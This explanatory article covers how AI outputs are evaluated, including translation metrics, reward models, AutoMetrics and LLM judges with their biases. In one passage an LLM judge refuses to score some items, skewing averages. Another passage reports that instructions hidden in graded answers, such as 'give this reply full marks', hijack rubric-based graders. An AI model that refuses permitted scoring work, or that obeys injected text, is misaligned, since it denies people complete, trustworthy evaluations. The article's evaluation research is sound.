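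Lavie and colleagues don't have a full explanation. The passages were longer and harder than before, and the test covered more languages. Some of the translation systems had also been trained against metrics like COMET. When the organisers removed the systems most likely to have been trained this way, COMET-22's system-level figure rose to 0.770, against 0.786 for chrF, closing about four fifths of the gap. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use quality metrics to choose among candidate translations, and say that the human ranking will supersede it.

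In 2026, COMET-22 was slightly ahead of chrF on segments but still behind on systems, and the LLM judge beat both. Most of the 2025 references came from professional translators working from scratch, but WMT (2026) planned to produce its references by editing machine translations or selecting synthetic ones. This change could affect any metric that compares outputs with a reference, so the 2026 results aren't a clean retest of the surprising 2025 result.

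The evidence is better on what happens when the subject matter changes. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) tested metrics on biomedical translations. Metrics fitted to human ratings lost substantially more accuracy than overlap formulas did. They also lost more than metrics that used pretrained networks without fitting them to quality ratings, which suggests that the fitting caused much of the loss. In 2022, WMT's organisers had described fitted metrics as "robust to different domains".

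The metrics also often missed a kind of error that was new to the 2025 contest. Some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic, or produced standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Human raters gave many of these translations less than 10 points out of 100. The organisers used F1 to measure how well each metric flagged such failures. F1 is high only when a metric catches most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, a second human rater scored 86%, COMET-22 scored 42%, and chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation, scored 17%. For Bhojpuri, an Indian language, the human rater scored 78% and COMET-22 scored 30%. These results probably overstate the metrics' performance, because the organisers chose the best cut-off for each one afterwards.

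*XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found evidence that equally good translations get different scores in different languages. A developer who averages COMET scores over 20 languages may therefore rank two systems differently than people would.

### Reward models

Four stars may mean "excellent" to one customer and "fine" to another. Chatbot developers often avoid this problem by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then fitting a reward model to the choices. The model gives each answer a score r, and the *Bradley-Terry formula* converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

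P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. If A scores 2 points more, it is 88%.

During training, the reward model, not the raters, scores both answers in a pair. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer people chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so pairs the model ranks in the wrong order change it the most.

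The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change them. So a score of 4 doesn't show that a refund reply is good enough to send, and the higher-scoring of two replies may still be bad. The formula also puts everyone's preferences on one scale. If half the shop's customers always prefer brief replies and the other half always prefer detailed ones, the best-fitting difference between a brief reply and a detailed one is 0. The resulting prediction of 50% is correct for a customer picked at random, but it doesn't describe any individual customer's taste.

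Researchers test reward models on answers whose quality they already know. In *RewardBench* (2024), each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the model is right if it scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version on which models score about 20 points lower on average. It has 1,865 cases in six categories, including factuality, mathematics and safety. Nearly all the cases have one chosen answer and three rejected ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026).

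The new format would lower scores even if the answers were no harder to tell apart. A model that picks the better answer in 90% of pairs, and makes its mistakes independently, would rank the right answer above all three rejected ones only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the format alone would lower scores by less than this, but it probably accounts for some of the 20-point drop.

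These benchmarks also don't directly measure whether a reward model can predict the next person's preference. A mathematics item tests whether the model scores the correct answer higher, but people might prefer a wrong answer that is better presented. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks covered by the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), tests whether a model confuses presentation with correctness by checking that its scores respond to small changes in content and not to changes in style.

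Researchers disagree about how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences. Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate highly with later performance. Both teams were introducing new benchmarks, so each had a reason to find that the older benchmark fell short.

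### AutoMetrics and small sets of ratings

Reward models typically need thousands of labels, which a team with a new product won't have. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to work with fewer than 100. It scores each output with many existing and newly generated metrics, then learns which of those scores correlate with human approval, rather than learning from the text directly.

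An LLM reads a description of the task and some rated examples, then generates 17 candidate evaluators. By default, ten are LLM judges that each apply one criterion, and five are judges with rubrics. The other two are judges whose prompts the system has tuned with examples or automatic rewriting. The system adds these 17 to a bank of 48 published metrics, then uses a search program and an LLM to pick the 30 that look most relevant.

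The next step is to weight them. With 30 metrics and only 80 ratings, ordinary regression could easily fit noise, especially since many of the metrics measure nearly the same thing. Ryan and colleagues use *partial least squares*, which looks for the weighted combination of metrics that varies most closely with the human ratings:

w* = the w of length 1 that maximises cov(Xw, y)²

Here X holds the metric scores, rescaled so that each metric has the same average and spread, y the human ratings, and w the weights. Each metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. Suppose the shop has two metrics, and "explains the decision" has a correlation of 0.4 while "sounds polite" has 0.3. Their weights would be 0.8 and 0.6. A reply one standard deviation above average on explanation and one below on politeness would score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, slightly better than average.

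The system keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits them again and drops any generated metric whose weight is negative. It then writes a report listing the remaining metrics and their weights, so the shop could see that explanations seem to matter more to its customers than politeness.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks using *Kendall's tau*. This takes every pair of outputs and subtracts the share that the evaluator orders differently from people from the share that it orders the same way. A tau of 1 means the same ranking, and 0 means no relationship. They compared AutoMetrics with an LLM judge that received the instructions originally written for human raters. Both used the model Qwen3-32B:

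| Task | Human feedback | LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | Score from 1 to 100 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot answers | Helpfulness from 1 to 5 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completion | Suggestion accepted or rejected | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics comes out ahead on every task, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all of them except code completion. The paper's headline claim is a gain of up to 33.4%, on product descriptions, although the figures in its table give 40%. With GPT-4o-mini instead of Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics scored −0.034 on the travel plan task, which had only 37 training examples, while the plain LLM judge scored 0.199.

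None of these correlations is high. Without ties, a tau of 0.316 would mean ordering about 66% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the human ratings, which limits any evaluator. Still, American Express, whose researchers worked on the project, is too generous when it calls AutoMetrics "a reliable proxy for how people actually judge quality" in *When Human Feedback Is Scarce, How Do You Evaluate AI?* (2026).

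AutoMetrics does make good use of very little data. By comparison, a small language model fitted directly to the ratings reached a tau of only 0.054 on product descriptions, with 57 training examples. On the three datasets where Ryan and colleagues varied the number of ratings, AutoMetrics' performance levelled off at about 80. With fewer than 80, they recommend leaving out the bank of published metrics, because some of those metrics will correlate with approval by chance.

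### New outputs and new users

COMET's failures on Serbian and the high scores for BABEL essays probably have much the same cause. A trained evaluator learns which features went along with approval in its data, and those may not be the features people approved of. This hardly matters while new outputs resemble the old ones. But if the shop replaces its staff with an LLM that writes 200 words about everything, length will no longer be a sign of effort, and the formula will overrate nearly every reply. The formula can also fail when the users change, for example if new business customers want an invoice number where earlier customers wanted sympathy.

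The team can collect new ratings, refit the evaluator and test it on held-out data. With a method like AutoMetrics, the rating might take an afternoon. Refitting is often the right thing to do, but more recent ratings don't guarantee much improvement. MetricX-25, another translation metric, starts from a newer network than COMET-22, and its developers fitted it to WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. In the 2025 contest, the version that used references scored 0.727 at the system level, compared with 0.709 for COMET-22, and both scored 0.539 at the segment level.

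A held-out test also covers only the kinds of output and user that the team held out. If the team splits its data at random, replies to the same customer, or copies of the same template, can end up in both the training and test sets. The number of examples can also make the data look more varied than it is. In one experiment, Ryan and colleagues scored 200 runs of an airline-service agent, but these were eight runs on each of only 25 tasks. AutoMetrics selected five metrics, then discarded two because they had negative weights. The researchers warn that metrics built from so few tasks may reflect quirks of the data.

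A stricter test would hold out all the data from certain customers, from the latest month or from one version of the assistant. The team should also measure accuracy separately for each group. If the evaluator is right about 90% of replies to households and 50% of replies to businesses, and businesses make up 5% of the held-out data, its overall accuracy is still 88%. The shop could then expand into business sales with an evaluator that does no better than chance on those replies.

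Even a careful split of the ratings into training and test sets can't show whether the ratings reflect what customers wanted, or whether the predictions will stay accurate once developers train the assistant to score well on them.

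## How does an LLM judge reach a verdict?

Unlike a trained evaluator, which learns its standard from old ratings, an LLM judge applies a standard written in its prompt. The judge is usually a general-purpose model with no extra training, so a team can start judging outputs before it has collected any ratings.

### One judgement from start to finish

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its replies explain refund decisions clearly. For each reply, a program assembles a prompt with up to six parts:

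1. an instruction, such as "Rate the shop's reply to this customer"
2. the criterion, such as "Clarity (1–5): the customer can tell what the shop decided and why, without having read its policy"
3. the reply itself, with the customer's email and the refund policy
4. sometimes a reference answer, for example a reply that an experienced member of staff wrote to the same email
5. a request for reasoning, such as "First quote the sentence that explains the decision"
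6. an output format, such as structured data with one field for the explanation and one for the score

The model reads all this as one text and continues it one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It might write that the reply mentions the 14-day limit but not the date the limit passed, then give a score of 3. A second program finds the 3, checks that it is on the scale and stores it as a number.

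The order of the fields matters because each token can depend only on the text before it. If the score comes first, the explanation can't influence it, though many newer models also reason before they start their answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes one format in which the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and then justifies it, and another in which the explanation field must stay empty.

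An LLM judge reads the reply in the same text as its instructions, so it can also follow an instruction inside the reply, such as "give this reply full marks". *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that attacks using instructions hidden in answers succeeded 56.9% of the time on average across rubric-based graders.

Extracting the score can also go wrong. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo compare two responses and end its answer with a 1 or a 2 to indicate the better one, and a program read the last character. If the model had ended with "Response 2.", the program would have read the full stop instead of the number. Developers can avoid this by forcing the output into a schema. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, does this.

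A schema doesn't help if the model refuses to answer. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge refused a quarter of the items about relevance, while another refused none of them. Refusals aren't random, so they can skew the average score. If a judge refuses to score the 20 emails out of 100 that mention an injury, the average for the other 80 leaves out the customers the shop should worry about.

### Criteria in ordinary language

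Because developers can state the criteria in ordinary language, LLM judges took over work that rules couldn't do. A manager can quickly write "the customer can tell what the shop decided and why", even though nobody has a formula for it. When business customers start to need invoice numbers, the shop can change the standard just as quickly by adding a line to the prompt instead of collecting new ratings.

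*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of an LLM judge, using GPT-4 to rate summaries of news articles. It measured agreement with human ratings by *Spearman correlation*, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over four qualities, including coherence and relevance, the correlation was 0.514 for the GPT-4 judge, 0.474 for the trained evaluator UniEval and 0.165 for ROUGE-L. The judge needed no reference summaries and no training for the task.

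Other fields have since adopted the method. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which LLMs judged outputs such as clinical notes, diagnostic reasoning and answers to medical questions. Nearly all the studies set up their judges with prompts, and some also gave them clinical guidelines or drug references to check the outputs against.

But because the standard is easy to change, it can be changed by accident. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared judge designs across 10 reasoning models. When the judges classified answers as accurate or inaccurate, detailed prompts cut their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while design choices rarely affected their accuracy. This implies that the judges passed fewer wrong answers but failed more right ones. If the shop rewrites the judge's prompt halfway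 through a project, scores may fall even if the assistant's answers haven't got worse.

### Four designs

| Design | What the judge returns | What it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one output | A score or a pass/fail | Questions about a single output, such as whether it matches the policy | Many outputs get the same score |
| Choosing between two | A, B or a tie | Tone, persuasiveness and other matters of taste | The winner may still be bad |
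| Checking against a reference | A score or a match | Questions with a known answer | Someone has to write the references |
| Marking a rubric item by item | A verdict on each criterion | Long outputs with several separate requirements | Someone has to choose the criteria and weights |

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends pairwise comparison for subjective qualities, where it tends to agree better with people, and direct scoring for objective ones such as faithfulness. A pairwise comparison would favor a reply that invents one clause of a shop's refund policy over a reply that invents three, even though the shop shouldn't send either.

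Pairwise prompts can involve several steps. In *PopAlign* (2024), the judge first writes its own answer to the user's question, then compares both candidates with it and chooses a label from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". The judge uses its own answer as a reference, so a mistake in that answer can distort the comparison. Comparing every pair also takes many judgments. Ten versions of a reply need 10 scores but 45 comparisons, or 90 if each pair is run in both orders to guard against a preference for the first reply.

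The evidence for pairwise comparison is mixed. In one study that *SoK* covers, a GPT-5.4 grader agreed more closely with attorneys' rankings of legal answers when it compared answers in pairs than when it used a rubric. In another, on US exams, a pairwise judge that also had the rubric did only as well as ordinary rubric grading.

Developers often combine the designs. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, gives its judge the task, a reference solution and the candidate answer, in that order. The judge then scores the answer on ten dimensions, including the correctness of the result and the quality of the legal argument.

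A reference helps only if the judge uses it properly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the references in question-answering tests with ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, and found that the judges often failed to follow them. The shop could have the same problem if its reference says 14 days and the model has learned that shops usually allow 30. Even with a correct reference, a judge may still score answers badly. In a Polish study covered by *SoK*, a judge had both the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, but gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three.

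### G-Eval's weighted score

LLM judges usually return whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and on some tasks they give nearly every output a 3. Liu and colleagues designed G-Eval to separate outputs that would otherwise tie.

The model first turns the task and the criterion into a short list of evaluation steps, such as finding the article's main points and checking that the summary covers them. The prompt then combines these steps with the article, the summary and a form that has a blank for the score. Before a model fills the blank, it assigns a probability to each possible token. G-Eval multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

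score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

If the model assigns 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5, the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. If it assigns 90% to 4 and 10% to 5, the score is 4.1. The most likely whole number is 4 in both cases, so an ordinary judge would probably have given both outputs a 4.

GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times per item and estimated the probabilities from how often each score appeared. Twelve 4s and eight 5s, for example, average 4.4 with a standard error of about 0.11, so a gap between 4.4 and 4.3 could easily be noise.

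The weighting raised GPT-4's Spearman correlation only slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514, and raised the weaker GPT-3.5's from 0.346 to 0.401. The weighted score also doesn't show how the model's probability was spread across the ratings. Equal probability on 3 and 5 gives 4.0, and so does putting all the probability on 4, though a person might want to read the first output and skip the second.

### Adding up a rubric

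With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion and a program combines the marks:

rubric score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the output satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. The shop might use four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct refund amount | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains the decision | 3 | 1 | 1 |
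| Says when the money will arrive | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Acknowledges the customer's frustration | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reply A scores (4 + 3 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.8, and reply B scores (0 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 10 = 0.6. With a pass mark of 0.6, the shop would send reply B and promise the wrong amount, because the formula lets minor merits make up for a serious fault. FrontierCode prevents this with a rule that missing an essential requirement means a score of zero.

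A rubric's weights can also decide the winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to "How can I get to campus?" One meets the first two of four criteria by naming two travel options and mentioning the cost. The other meets the last two by picking a single option and staying within 12 words. If the first two criteria weigh 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the second answer wins by the same margin, so a rubric that lists the four criteria without weights doesn't determine a winner.

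A judge can mark the whole rubric in one call or mark each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main results to avoid the *halo effect*, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. Four criteria then require four calls. Separate marking works best if each criterion tests one thing, so "explains the decision politely" should be split into two items.

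Some criteria describe faults, such as "promises a date that the policy doesn't guarantee". When the judge answers yes to one of these, the program has to deduct points. If it adds points for every yes, it will reward the fault.

### Testing the design choices

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested several of these choices on judges of AI agents that do office work by calling software tools. Each of the 3,808 synthetic tasks came with a list of available tools and a correct sequence of two to five calls. Five models planned the calls, and six LLM judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria: choice of tools, structure of the inputs, order of the calls and coverage of the request. A program scored the same criteria by comparing the plan with the correct sequence.

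*Alignment* is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's scores and the program's. If the judge gives 1 for order and the program gives 0.75, alignment on that point is 75%. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a program rather than people, although one human annotator agreed with the program on 92.7% of the points in 120 tasks. Like raw agreement, alignment does not correct for chance.

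| Design choice | Judge | Change in alignment, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Structured rubric for each point instead of a free-form prompt | Qwen3-32B | +4.8 to +6.5 |
| The same | QwQ-32B | +3.9 on easy tasks, +2.4 on medium, −0.8 on hard |
| Showing the correct sequence | QwQ-32B | +3.5 |
| The same | GPT-5.4 | −1.5 |
| The same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3.9 |
| Switching on reasoning | QwQ-32B | 0.3 at most |

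The structured rubric produced the largest gain, but Verma and colleagues tested it on only two pairings of a judge with a planning model. The rubric prompt also used a different output format from the free-form prompt, so part of the gain may come from the format rather than the criteria.

Surprisingly, showing a judge the right answer could make it less accurate. Verma and colleagues think the two judges relied too heavily on the reference and penalised plans that did the same job in a different order. This explains the result only partly, because the program also compares the order with the reference. A judge that did the same should agree with the program more, unless it penalised deviations more harshly.

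In a control experiment, they gave Gemini the reference for a different task. Its alignment on hard tasks was 78.9%, the same as with the correct reference and well below the 84.6% it reached with none. If Gemini had been copying the reference, the wrong one should have lowered alignment more than the correct one. The presence of a reference, or the different prompt that came with it, may have made Gemini stricter regardless of the reference's content. However, the main results give 82.2% for the correct reference in the same setting, so the match may be less exact than it looks.

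The tiny effect of reasoning contrasts with an older result. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that ChatGPT's ratings consistently correlated better with human ratings when it had to explain them. Both results could be right, because Chiang and Lee used an older model and compared its ratings with people's, while Verma and colleagues tested reasoning in a single judge against a program. A team can check whether reasoning helps its own judge by running it with and without reasoning on outputs that people have already labelled.

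### What a verdict is evidence of

An LLM judge reaches a verdict by generating text that is likely to come after the rubric in its prompt. It doesn't execute the rubric as a program would, so its verdict can differ from the one the rubric requires, even when the rule is simple.

Pan, Xia and colleagues tested this without requiring the judge to read any responses. For each of five criteria, they told the judge in the prompt whether response A was better, response B was better, or the two were equal. The judge could name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each was better on at least one criterion, the correct verdict was "underdetermined". They told the judge not to weight or count the criteria.

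Six openly available models, run without reasoning, made no mistakes when one response was better overall or the two were equal. When each response had an advantage, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases, depending on the model. After the researchers swapped the labels A and B, a model chose the same response again in 577 instances, and that response had always won on more criteria. The models behaved as if they were taking a majority vote, which the prompt had forbidden.

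The three models tested with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements, so the failure isn't inherent in LLM judges. Judging real text is harder. When the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol compared actual responses using a rubric that left the trade-off open, it named a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 cases. Even under an explicit rule, it named a winner in 16 of 45 cases in which human raters agreed that each response had an advantage. In those 16 cases, it may have followed the rule but marked the individual criteria differently from the raters.

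Some judges give a score for each criterion and an overall score. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how much of the variation in the overall scores the criterion scores could explain. The share ranged from 74% for GPT-4o-mini to 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. When the share is low, a team can't present the overall score as a measure of its rubric, though the score may still be right, since it may reflect something important that the rubric left out. It is safer to have the judge score each criterion and a program add the scores, although each criterion score is still the model's judgment.

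A judge's written reasons may not explain its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the features of the text that determined the verdict, and warns that judges can write persuasive explanations citing features that didn't affect it. An explanation can still be useful to a reviewer. If the judge writes that the reply misquotes the returns policy, the reviewer can check the policy. But confirming the misquotation doesn't show that it lowered the score.

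*Faithful or Fabricated?* proposes keeping the texts fixed and changing a cue that shouldn't affect the verdict. The shop could submit the same reply twice, once labelled "written by a trainee" and once "written by a senior manager". If the score rises and the explanation now includes praise for the reply's authority, the label has influenced both. If neither changes, the shop can rule out only that label as an influence.

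## How reliable are LLM judges' verdicts?

The best-known figure about LLM judges, that they agree with people more than 80% of the time, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a study of GPT-4 and other early judges. Judges have improved a great deal since then, but a single agreement figure still doesn't show the errors that matter most to a team relying on a judge.

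### Where the 80% comes from

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. If its two verdicts conflicted, Zheng and colleagues counted the pair as a tie.

The table covers the first part of each question. The kappas follow from the paper's agreement and chance rates.

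| Comparisons counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with ties as a third label | 66% (kappa 0.49) | 63% (kappa 0.45) | 33% |
| Only those where both chose a winner | 85% (kappa 0.70) | 81% (kappa 0.62) | 50% |

By either measure, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But the well-known 85% figure leaves out more than a third of the comparisons, presumably the closest ones. The chatbots also differed greatly in quality, from GPT-4 down to a model that hadn't been trained for conversation. Agreement was nearly 100% when one chatbot was much better than the other and about 70% when they were close. A shop comparing two versions of the same refund assistant can expect agreement closer to 70%.

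### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest recent test is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models in March and April 2026, using three benchmarks that measure different things. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred. *JudgeBench* (2024) has difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The third is RewardBench, the test for reward models. The table gives kappa for six of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets:

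| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

A team that chose its judge by MT-Bench would prefer Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5.4, although Llama is much worse at telling which answer is correct. Part of the difference between the MT-Bench and JudgeBench rankings is noise. All 21 judges score between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, with neighbours less than 0.01 apart on average, so tiny differences move a judge several places. Their JudgeBench scores range from 0.271 to 0.875, a spread too wide to dismiss as noise.

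JudgeBench also shows how much the best judges have improved. When it came out in 2024, a GPT-4o judge got about 57% of the pairs right, only slightly better than guessing. Norman and colleagues measured raw agreement of 67% for GPT-4o and 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suppressed the models' reasoning where they could, so some judges may do better in normal use.

### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

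Norman and colleagues claim that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They call the difference "kappa deflation" and find that it is 34 to 41 points for every judge. They attribute it to chance agreement, but the arithmetic doesn't support that explanation.

If people and the judge choose between two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. According to the paper, however, MT-Bench has three balanced labels (A, B and tie) and a chance rate of about a third, which would raise kappa to 0.775. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%. With two labels, that would require both raters to favor the same answer slot, each choosing it about 82% of the time.

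This is probably because the two figures cover different comparisons. The paper defines raw agreement to exclude comparisons that people called a tie. It doesn't state whether kappa also excludes them, but it lists MT-Bench's labels as A, B and tie, which suggests that kappa includes ties.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs and call 20 of them ties. The judge never calls a tie, splits its choices evenly between A and B, and agrees with people on 85% of the other 80 pairs. Its agreement over all 100 is 68%, chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47. Of the claimed drop from 0.85 to 0.48, correcting for chance explains 15 points, and ties could explain the other 22.

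The other results fit this explanation. RewardBench has no ties, so GPT-5.4's raw agreement of 94.0% there should give a kappa of 0.88, and Norman and colleagues report 0.879. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues' 2023 figures for GPT-4 on MT-Bench imply a kappa of 0.49.

So 85% and 0.48 can both be correct, but the gap between them doesn't measure how much chance inflates agreement. A kappa of 0.48 is also about what two people reach when judging MT-Bench answers (0.45 on the first part of the questions and 0.51 on the second). The kappa is low mostly because people often disagree about whether either answer is better.

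### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

A verdict is *valid* if it depends on what it is supposed to measure. Repeatable verdicts can still be invalid. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts every time, regardless of which answer was better.

Norman and colleagues tested repeatability by running judges several times on the same comparisons, and position bias by swapping the order of the answers. In the table, repeatability is 1 if every run gives the same verdicts. Position bias is how far one answer slot's share of wins is from 50% when each pair appears in both orders, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

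| Judge on MT-Bench | Repeatability | Position bias | Verdicts that change with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge but also had the strongest position bias, choosing the response in one slot about 69% of the time. A team that selected a judge on repeatability alone would have chosen the most biased one.

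MiniMax has almost no position bias on average, yet nearly a fifth of its verdicts change when the two answers swap places. Some of that is ordinary inconsistency, since it is also less likely to give the same verdict when asked again. But a judge can also favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others, and these preferences cancel out on average. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), a small study with 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini had no significant preference for either position overall, but it did on 24 of the individual questions.

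Some verdicts change from run to run even when the order is fixed and the model's randomness setting is zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found this with two judges from different families, although the same system won overall in all ten reruns. One system was from a stronger tier than the other, so the winner was probably easy to identify. A team can often trust a judge to rank two clearly different systems even if it can't trust the judge's verdict on one refund email.

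### Position bias now

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order of the answers. GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. The newest models do much better. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. After they subtracted the verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt again, swapping the answers had hardly any effect.

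Position bias remains a problem because it depends on the task as well as the model. Norman and colleagues measured a modest bias of 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on news summaries and classed 908 of its judgements as biased. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 biased judgements on the same data and a much weaker preference for the second position.

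Cheaper judges can also bring the problem back. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges and were more consistent when given the same prompt twice. But all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Emotional language affected them even more. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

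### Length

In an early test of length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the new version before the original list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Norman and colleagues (2026) found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is encouraging, but the measure doesn't hold quality constant. If the longer answers in a test happen to be slightly worse, a judge biased toward length could still show no correlation. The result also comes from a single prompt, and they warn against assuming that it holds for other prompts.

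Deliberately padding an answer is a better test, because the padded version can be compared with the original. The CALM benchmark padded only the worse answers, so it could detect judges that reward extra words but not judges that penalize them. Lukassen and colleagues built on CALM and padded the better answers as well. A changed verdict isn't always a mistake, though. Both answers in each pair were correct and the better one was only clearer, so padding it may remove its advantage.

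### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. They had too little data to tell whether this was favouritism, and Norman and colleagues didn't test for it.

A judge's bias toward its own model's answers is hard to measure because those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. Its four judges came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and each compared answers by other models from all four. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi answers. But Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's were the weakest, so the difference between the two judges could reflect answer quality as well as bias.

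The researchers had different judges evaluate the same answers. Judges gave answers from their own model family about 55% of the support, while judges from other families gave those answers about 48%, a difference of 6.7 points. All four families showed the effect, with Yi's at 7.6 points, and it remained after the researchers controlled for people's ratings of the same answers. The models are from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different now.

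One plausible cause is familiarity. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the judges, word for word, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. A judge could favour writing that resembles its own without recognising the author.

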